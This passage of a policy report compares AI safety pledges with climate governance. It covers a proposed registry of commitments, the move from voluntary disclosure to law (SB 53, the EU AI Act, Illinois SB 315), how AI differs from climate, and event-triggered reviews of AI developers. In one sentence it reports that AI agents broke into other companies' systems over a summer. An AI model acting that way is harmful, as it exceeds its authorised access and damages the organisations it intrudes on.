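Money is another obstacle for the UN bodies. According to IISD, the UN's approved regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026 largely follows a proposal to cut almost 19% of staff posts. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* reports that the UN began the year with no cash reserves and that governments owed the regular budget about $2.8 billion by the end of April. New work without its own funding would be an early candidate for cuts.

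Of the four, the network is best qualified to judge whether a company has quietly changed a test. But keeping a registry is mostly clerical work, and the OECD is best placed to do it because it has a permanent staff and already publishes companies' answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire. Its members are mostly rich democracies, which might put off Chinese signatories such as Zhipu AI. The registry should therefore be easy to copy, so that the UN or anyone else can keep a duplicate and present it at the Global Dialogue.

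### The costs of permanence

A permanent body can be too slow for AI. Climate negotiators have not agreed on the features of a nationally determined contribution (NDC) in eight years, while an AI company can rewrite its safety framework several times in one year. If governments had to agree on how to record each change, a registry of AI commitments would always be out of date. Its staff should be able to add documents without permission.

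The companies might also capture the registry. In Bonn in June 2026, many countries complained of "coordinated attacks" on science by fossil-fuel interests. AI companies have just as much reason to influence a body that could embarrass them, and they employ many of the people qualified to work there, so they should not fund the registry or lend it staff. It also helps to keep the registry's job narrow, because a company can argue for months about a grade but not about the date it published a document.

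The hardest problem to prevent is that, over time, people can come to treat holding the meeting as the achievement. Estimates of registered participants at COP31 range from 60,000 (Dinakar) to 124,611 (Daily Sabah), and even the lower figure is very large for a conference with such modest results. Giving the registry an expiry date would force governments to ask whether it is still useful. Governments set a similar limit at the climate talks in Antalya, where they chose UNEP to host their technology centre for an initial term of five years.

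### The smallest office that would work

An office for AI commitments could begin with five tasks:

1. Keep the original text of every promise and each later version, with dates.
2. Maintain a calendar of what is due, and remind companies before each deadline.
3. Publish a list of late documents automatically, without a vote.
4. Place every overdue promise on the next summit's agenda, unless the host removes it and gives a reason in public.
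5. Write a short handover document for each new host.

Five employees could probably keep an AI pledge cycle going between summits. At €150,000 a year each, plus €250,000 a year for the website, translation and travel, they would cost €1 million a year, less than 1% of what the UNFCCC secretariat expects to spend. Five governments could each contribute €200,000 a year for five years. If one withdrew, the remaining €800,000 would still cover all the salaries, whereas the climate secretariat needed money from a private foundation when its largest contributor stopped paying.

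None of this requires a treaty. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates could agree on the five tasks before June 2027, ask the OECD to host the office, and invite later hosts to accept the same rules. The office would not judge whether promises are strong enough, a job outside groups already do, and it could not make companies keep them.

The arrangement would also depend on hosts accepting the agenda rule. A government that wanted a friendly summit could remove the six companies without frameworks from the agenda, but it would have to explain its decision publicly.

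## From voluntary disclosure to legal duty

A summit office could list a company's safety framework as overdue, but only a government could fine the company. Corporate climate reporting took about two decades to move from voluntary questionnaires to legal duties, and governments and courts have since withdrawn some of those duties. AI reporting went from the first company safety framework to binding law in about two years.

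### How climate disclosure became compulsory

The process started in 2002, when 35 institutional investors with about $4.5 trillion in assets backed the first questionnaire from CDP, the nonprofit whose data later showed how many 2020 climate targets had disappeared. CDP asked the world's 500 largest listed companies the same questions about their emissions and climate risks, so readers could compare the answers. It later began grading companies, and those that ignore an investor's request get an F. More than 20,000 companies now respond in a typical year.

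Financial regulators wanted climate information in companies' annual financial filings, which directors are accountable for. In 2015, the G20's finance ministers and central bankers asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to examine climate risk. The board set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), with Michael Bloomberg as chair. Its 2017 recommendations list 11 disclosures on governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. In one of them, the company describes how its business would cope in different climate scenarios, including one in which warming stays at 2°C or below.

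As with the Seoul commitments, organisations found it much easier to endorse the recommendations than to follow them. More than 4,800 had endorsed them by the time the task force disbanded in October 2023. Its last review of public companies found that 58% reported on at least five of the 11 items for 2022, but only 4% reported on all of them.

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) turned the TCFD recommendations into a detailed climate standard in June 2023. Large investors and securities regulators had pressed for one global baseline to replace several competing ones. The ISSB is part of the IFRS Foundation, whose accounting rules most countries use. The standard covers all of the TCFD recommendations and adds precise requirements, including figures for scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions. An auditor can check a company's report against the standard, but each government decides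 whether companies have to use it.

Governments supplied the legal duties, and some added outside checks and penalties:

- **United Kingdom:** Listed companies have had to report their emissions since 2013. From April 2022, more than 1,300 large companies and financial institutions also had to report along TCFD lines.
- **European Union:** The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 was to cover about 50,000 companies. It requires an outside check of each report, called assurance, and leaves penalties to member states.
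- **California:** SB 253, signed in 2023, requires large companies to report emissions and allows fines of up to $500,000 a year.
- **Australia:** The largest companies report under rules based on the ISSB standard for financial years that began in or after January 2025.

### What governments and courts took back

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, with three Democratic commissioners voting for it and two Republicans against. The proposal had drawn more than 24,000 comments over two years, according to the Associated Press' *SEC moves to repeal rule* (2026). The rule would have required public companies to disclose their main climate risks. Larger companies would also have had to disclose their emissions, with an outside attestation, if these mattered to investors.

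No company ever had to comply with the SEC's climate disclosure rule. Business groups and Republican states sued, and the SEC suspended the rule on 4 April 2024. It stopped defending the rule in March 2025, after the change of president. A federal appeals court then put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). On 29 May 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal the whole rule, arguing that it had lacked the authority to adopt it and that the costs were not justified. The public could comment until 3 August, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026).

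The European Union has since narrowed its directive. The European Commission proposed the cuts in February 2025, saying that reporting costs were hurting European companies' competitiveness. In April 2025, EU lawmakers gave two more years to companies that had not yet started reporting. A law adopted in February 2026 then limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, which leaves fewer than 10,000 of the original 50,000. Those companies still need outside assurance of their reports, but the EU dropped its plan to make that assurance stricter.

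California's laws have partly survived so far. SB 253 applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. A companion law, SB 261, would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report their climate-related financial risks every two years. Business groups sued in 2024, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended SB 261 in November 2025. Greenberg Glusker's *Reporting In Limbo* (2025) notes that the state responded by opening a public docket where companies could file the same reports voluntarily.

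The Ninth Circuit ruled on SB 253 and SB 261 on 9 November 2026, one day before the first SB 253 reports were due. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges let the duty to report scope 1 and 2 emissions stand, treating these figures as commercial speech, which US governments may regulate more freely than other speech. They blocked scope 3 reporting, which was due to begin in 2027, because it concerns the conduct of other companies. SB 261 stays suspended because it makes companies express predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

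If the shoe company from the earlier example is large enough for SB 253 to apply, it has to report 50,000 tonnes and can leave out the other 950,000. The state law now has the same gap as the weakest net-zero pledges.

California had also argued that disclosure would counter misleading climate claims. According to Morrison Foerster, the judges found too little evidence of such claims and did not consider it inherently misleading for a company to lobby against climate laws while using green branding. But National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists preventing misleading speech among the interests the judges accepted.

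The ruling isn't final. A lower court still has to decide whether the scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, California will probably lose the power to enforce any of the law. WilmerHale told clients in *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) that the decision changed nothing about this year's reports.

### Whether compulsory reporting cut emissions

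The best evidence suggests that compulsory reporting of direct emissions reduces them by 7 or 8%. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar et al., 2021) compares listed UK companies, which became subject to a reporting rule in 2013, with similar European companies that had no such duty. Both groups already measured emissions at their industrial sites for the EU carbon market, so there were reliable figures from before and after the rule. The UK companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

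Two studies of the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which publishes emissions for individual industrial sites, found effects of similar size. One of them, *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023), found that sites reduced emissions by 7.9% after disclosure began. Tomar attributes much of this to companies comparing their sites with competitors', partly because they expected future climate laws. If that is right, reporting in a common format can reduce emissions somewhat even without public criticism.

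Yang, Muller and Liang studied only power plants. Plants that had to report their emissions cut them by 7% per unit of electricity, but companies that also owned plants too small to report shifted some emissions to those plants. An AI company could similarly move risky work to models that a reporting law doesn't cover. In September 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed ending the reporting programme for most sites.

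None of these studies tests scope 3 figures or written accounts of climate risk. The Ninth Circuit judges faulted California for submitting no relevant evidence that scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

Mésonnier and Nguyen come closest to testing the broader kind of disclosure. They studied a French law that since 2016 has required institutional investors, but not banks, to report on their climate risks and policies. The investors cut their financing of fossil fuel companies by about 40% compared with investors the law did not cover. Others may have bought the shares and bonds instead, so the study doesn't show that emissions fell.

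### From safety frameworks to AI law

Writing a safety framework was a voluntary company policy in 2023, a summit promise in 2024 and a legal duty in California from January 2026. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it allows fines for developers that don't follow their own frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days, which provides some of what a public version history would.

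California's law makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. Suppose the invented AI company's framework includes its 20% limit on the laboratory-planning test. If it deploys a model that scored 24%, California can fine it up to $1 million. But if it first raises the limit to 30% and explains why, it can deploy the same model legally.

The European Union started with legislation. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models to document them. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce severe risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 describes how to meet these duties, and companies that sign its safety chapter commit to a framework much like the one companies promised at Seoul. Companies that don't sign the code still have to comply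 with the Act.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the earlier laws, which rely mostly on developers' own reports. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a developer's framework must also address risks from internal use, which neither the Seoul text nor the White House accord clearly covers.

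The table shows which voluntary promises have become duties.

| Voluntary promise | Law | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework | California SB 53 | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| Publish a safety framework | New York RAISE Act | Similar large developers | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 1 January 2027 |
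| Publish a safety framework and work with an outside auditor | Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Fines, with a separate limit for repeat violations | 1 January 2028 |
| Assess and reduce severe risks | EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
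| Assess and reduce severe risks | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Operators of systems above 10²⁶ operations that also meet other criteria | 30 million won, or about $20,000 | 22 January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year |
| Withhold a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds | None of these laws directly | – | – | – |

The Illinois law takes effect a year before its framework and audit duties do, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The details of the Korean law come from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

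The most demanding Seoul promise, to withhold a dangerous model, has gained legal force only indirectly. California can enforce the promise if it is in the company's current framework, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, or 3% of its turnover, while a $1 million fine in California would be about 0.005%. The Californian fine would hardly matter to a company that stood to lose billions by withholding a model, although a public finding that it had broken the law might worry its customers and investors more.

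AI law has also developed in a different order from climate law. Climate reporting had shared questions and a detailed standard before most governments added assurance and penalties. AI companies already face penalties, and will face audits in Illinois from 2028, but nobody has written a standard for dangerous-capability tests comparable to the ISSB's climate standard. An auditor will be able to tell whether a company followed its framework, but will have no agreed test for comparing the company's models with a competitor's.

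The Ninth Circuit's ruling may make these laws easier to challenge. A test score is a fact about a company's own product, much like its scope 1 emissions, but an assessment of catastrophic risk depends on predictions about uncertain events, and the judges objected to SB 261 partly because it required such predictions. A state could reply that the danger comes from the product itself, whereas SB 261 concerned what climate change might do to a business. At least one developer has already made a free-speech argument. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports that xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, partly over disclosures it regarded as compelled speech.

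### Do pledges prepare the ground for law?

Defenders of voluntary pledges often argue that the pledges let companies and governments try out rules before making them compulsory. If so, later laws should resemble earlier pledges, and many do. The UK adopted the TCFD's recommendations, and the ISSB built on them. California, New York and Illinois all require the kind of framework that companies promised at the Seoul summit, and South Korea now has its own law on severe risks.

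The resemblance doesn't prove that the pledges caused the laws. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, both before the Seoul summit. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed SB 53, which stays much closer to what companies had already promised. So the pledges probably influenced what the law contains more than whether lawmakers wanted one. They made a modest law easier to pass, but that law kept one of their weaknesses by letting each company set its own thresholds.

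The 2023 White House commitments are the clearest case of officials intending a pledge as a first step. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them and has since consulted for Anthropic and other companies, says the Biden administration knew that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough" and therefore followed up with an executive order (quoted in Sanger 2026). President Trump later cancelled the order. The SEC's climate rule, which drew heavily on the TCFD's recommendations, was no more successful. Years of voluntary practice can give a government a workable text for a rule, but they don't stop the next government from dropping it.

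A pledge can also acquire legal force without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that advertises a safety promise and secretly breaks it could be deceiving its customers, as the Paris court found TotalEnergies had done. Companies therefore have reason both to keep their promises and to make fewer of them.

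### Do pledges delay law?

The White House accord of September 2026 looks like strong evidence that they do. It followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, when public pressure for regulation was high. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, called the accord far better than waiting years for an international agreement, according to Sanger. Sacks is probably right that a treaty would take years, but Congress or a state could require outside audits much sooner, as Illinois had already shown.

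However, the administration had opposed AI regulation long before the accord. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump's executive order followed that December, and federal officials then tried several other approaches:

- In January 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports.
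- In March, the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considered too burdensome (Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026)).
- In April, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, whose law aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems.
- In July, the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

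None of these measures is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). They still had some effect. In May, before any court had ruled on its law, Colorado replaced it with a version that the privacy group EPIC says removes many safety and testing requirements. Illinois passed its audit law despite the same federal pressure. The accord therefore gave an existing campaign another argument but cannot explain why the campaign began.

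Congress hasn't treated the accord as a substitute for law either, although no AI safety bill had reached a House vote when the companies signed it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that combined strict duties with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. The draft would require audits every six months and allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. This bill would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

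After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed changing the bill so that stricter state laws would remain in force. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto the bill. But the election changed the prospects for federal law far more than the accord did.

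The climate cases suggest that voluntary schemes can also obstruct law by giving courts a reason to block mandatory disclosure. The Ninth Circuit judges who blocked scope 3 reporting cited voluntary reporting as a less burdensome alternative, and they said of SB 261 that California could encourage voluntary disclosure instead. An AI company challenging a disclosure law could cite the Seoul commitments or the accord in the same way. The state would then need evidence that the voluntary version had failed, such as the fact that six Seoul signatories still had no framework in December 2025.

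Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord's wording allows that it may eventually make sense to put the commitments into law. The federal Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. The force could recommend making the accord's audits compulsory, or cite the accord as a reason not to.

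## Where AI differs from climate in ways that change the lessons

AI rules have developed faster than climate rules, and the two problems differ in other ways too. People who have compared them disagree about whether climate is the right model for AI.

### Climate, nuclear weapons, aircraft or banks

In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) says AI diplomats should learn from the failures of the UN climate conferences, which took 21 meetings to produce the Paris Agreement. He argues that governments should start talks on binding AI rules now and draft a text they can adopt quickly if a severe risk becomes real. Since negotiations take years, governments that wait for proof of harm will start too late.

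Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* gives a more hopeful view of climate treaties as a guide, because they show that rival countries can cooperate. It acknowledges that countries can free-ride on the Paris Agreement, and that most experts who compare the two fields would rather copy the IPCC than a treaty. In Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio proposes combining Paris-style pledges with the testing and verification used in nuclear agreements.

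The nuclear model appeals mainly because governments have used inspections and controls on materials to limit a technology that rivals wanted for military advantage. Critics reply that rules designed for weapons fit AI badly because it is a general-purpose technology (see AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it shows which methods will not work for AI.

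Aviation offers common technical standards, audits and accident investigations. Palacio points out that nobody would board an aircraft if its safety depended only on the manufacturer's goodwill. The case for copying financial regulation is that bank supervisors can examine confidential records without publishing them, which would suit AI companies with secrets to protect. These models solve different problems, so governments can borrow from several.

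### A few developers instead of almost 200 countries

Governments accepted weak pledges at Paris partly to get nearly every country to join. That trade-off makes less sense for AI, because few companies can build the most capable models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot review of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A similar review of the countries responsible for most emissions would need far more people.

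*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI involves more diverse actors than climate does. This is true of the people who use and modify AI models, but much less true of the companies that train the most capable ones. A small group could therefore agree on strict rules for training and testing, while rules for using AI would need much wider participation.

Each absence also matters more because there are so few developers. Guiao warns in *Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?* that AI declarations could be fragile because the United States, home to most leading models, may refuse to sign them.

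### One failure can be enough

If country A misses its 2035 target by 10 million tonnes, it adds about 0.02% to a year's global emissions. Other countries can make up the difference, or country A can cut more later.

AI companies cannot always compensate for one another in this way. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. Nine companies then reduce their risk to 0.1%, while the tenth becomes careless and its risk rises to 5%. The average risk per company falls by about 40%, but the chance of at least one disaster is still about 6%, and nearly all of that comes from the tenth company.

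An AI stocktake should report the weakest company's performance as well as the average. Reviews also need to happen before a dangerous model is in use, since a company cannot take back model weights once somebody has stolen and copied them.

Some harms from AI, such as fraud and job losses, accumulate. Regular statistics, like the usage data companies promised at New Delhi, are more useful for these harms.

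### Companies control the evidence

Climate researchers can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use even if its government doesn't cooperate, but outsiders usually need an AI company's permission to find out how fast it is progressing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can withhold even when it cooperates. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

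Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This explanation serves Anthropic's interests, but it is plausible. A country's emissions figures don't help anyone else emit more, but a description of how to speed up AI research could increase the risk.

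Publication therefore cannot help as much with AI as it does with climate. Reviewers need access to evidence that the public will never see, and the right to say when a company has withheld something important. METR had that right and used it, but its readers still have to trust its judgment, so a second reviewer with the same access would be valuable.

Secrecy can also prevent inspections altogether. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how in 2001 the United States rejected a plan for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it was concerned about proprietary information and doubted that the inspections would catch a determined cheat.

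### When restraint helps a rival

A country that cuts its emissions faster than others may pay more for energy for a while, but it rarely becomes easier to attack. A government that slows AI development may fear becoming easier to attack, and a company that does so may fear losing its customers. Perlo and the Harvard International Review both count this rivalry among the limits of the climate comparison.

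Some of the research that Hatz reviews models AI competition as a cross between an arms race and a patent race. It finds that competition is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, and that better safety work can increase the risk if it encourages companies to deploy immature systems sooner.

Going first is therefore harder to sustain in AI than in climate policy. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call to slow down, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR's finding for October suggests that Anthropic itself was still speeding up, so a call for restraint achieves little without the coordination Amodei asked for.

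Rivals are more likely to accept limits that apply to both sides and that each can verify. Verification can work between rivals, as when the START treaties let American and Russian inspectors check each other's nuclear forces, but a dispute about something else can end it. Russia halted the inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

### Acting before scientists agree

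Perlo notes that governments began negotiating climate targets in 1995, before the strong scientific consensus of 2001, and concludes that disagreement about AI is no reason to wait. Climate history supports him on when to start, but it shows that scientific agreement doesn't guarantee success. The science was much firmer by the Copenhagen conference in 2009, and governments still failed to agree on a treaty.

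Experts also disagree unusually deeply about AI. Yoshua Bengio thinks AI might threaten humanity's existence, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun has called such claims "complete B.S." An expert panel could narrow this disagreement, but it would have to work much faster than the IPCC, which has produced six assessments in 37 years, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025).

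*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that major changes to international institutions require a crisis, although it credits the Montreal Protocol with swift action. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes that treaty's success partly to clear science and substitutes for the harmful chemicals. AI has no obvious substitute, so governments are more likely to need a crisis before they act.

Such an opportunity may not last. After the first atomic bombs, governments seriously discussed international control of nuclear technology, but the main American proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed as the Cold War began. Perlo's idea of preparing a text in advance makes most sense for moments like this, when leaders are briefly willing to act.

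### Chips as a control point

Nobody can easily stop a country from burning its own coal, but training a frontier model requires large numbers of advanced chips. Hatz describes proposals to control these chips much as governments control nuclear material, because the chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Under one proposal, "Chips for Peace", participating countries would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and jointly restrict chip supplies to countries that stay out.

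Controls on chips could give an AI agreement a direct penalty for leaving, which the Paris Agreement lacks. The Montreal Protocol had a similar penalty, since it restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

AI chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and anyone can copy a model once its weights are public. Countries left out of an agreement may also see its controls as an attempt to keep them behind. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for that reason, so an agreement needs to offer real benefits to countries that join.

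### How far AI moves in one pledge cycle

Climate negotiators can review pledges every five years because emissions change slowly. Even at the 5.7% annual cut that UNEP's pathway requires, global emissions would fall by only about a quarter in five years.

AI can change far more in that time. METR measures progress by the length of programming tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives lengths of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That 180-fold increase is about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. The pace has been faster since late 2024, so four months is a reasonable round figure for the doubling time.

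Doublings in a cycle = length of the cycle ÷ doubling time

If the length of tasks that AI models can manage doubles every four months, it doubles 15 times in a five-year cycle. It doubles four times in the 16 months between the New Delhi and Geneva summits, so the successor to a model that could manage 12-hour tasks in February 2026 would manage 192-hour tasks, or almost five weeks of full-time work, in June 2027.

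These figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and the table shows how much this uncertainty changes the result. The last row is a hypothetical slower case.

| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in five years | Growth in task length from New Delhi to Geneva |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 months | Opus 4.6 manages 66 hours | 17 | 24 times |
| 4 months | Round figure | 15 | 16 times |
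| 4.7 months | Opus 4.6 manages 12 hours | 13 | 11 times |
| 5.6 months | Opus 4.6 manages 5 hours | 11 | 7 times |
| 12 months | Invented slower case | 5 | 2.5 times |

AI may be advancing more slowly than benchmarks suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's benchmark with data on real work inside AI companies. On the benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview completed four-hour tasks 80% of the time. At the same success rate, AI could complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict.

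METR's study of Anthropic suggests that progress could also speed up, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. No one knows whether these trends will last five years. Fifteen doublings from 12 hours would mean a task that takes one person almost 190 years, which is a good reason not to treat the calculation as a forecast. Task length also doesn't measure danger, so a model that can work 16 times as long is not necessarily 16 times as risky.

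Even in the slower case, task length grows 32-fold in five years, so a five-year review would be too slow for AI under any of these assumptions.

### Reviews triggered by events

Governments could schedule reviews more often, but they would have to guess how fast AI will progress. Reviews triggered by a new model or a crossed threshold avoid this problem because their frequency rises and falls with the pace of progress, though each kind of trigger has gaps.

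| Trigger | Main advantage | What reviewers could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed date | A company cannot postpone it | Anything that happens between dates |
| A public release | Everyone can see it | Models that only employees use |
| The end of a large training run | It covers internal models | Later improvements that need little computing power |
| A test result above a threshold | It concentrates effort on dangerous models | Dangers that nobody tests for |
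| A serious incident | It responds to real events | The chance to prevent the first incident |

A model's release is a poor trigger for reviews because it misses models that have been trained but not released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, and that all three were still unreleased when METR published its assessment in November. Reviews triggered by training runs would have covered all three.

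They would also have required three reviews in about four months. METR's assessment alone took 11 weeks. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about half in that time. A thorough review of every model is therefore unrealistic, but a short check could follow each large training run, with a longer review every year and after any serious incident.

Weapons treaties offer the closest precedents. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection at 12 hours' notice, and the accused country cannot refuse. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and its members meet for a full review every five years. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees until 1991, and other countries learned its scale from defectors.

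The lack of inspections probably mattered more than the five-year interval, since more frequent meetings would not have exposed a hidden laboratory. Even when an event triggers a prompt inspection, somebody still has to act on the result. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and Russia protected it in the UN Security Council.

A company could also avoid a review by reporting a result just below the trigger. Reviewers should therefore be able to repeat the test, and the trigger should be well below the company's promised limit. If the invented company's 20% limit came with a review trigger at 15%, Model 1, which scored 14%, would go ahead without a review, but reviewers would examine Model 2, which scored 19%, before its release. They could then discover the extra training while there was still time to repeat the test.
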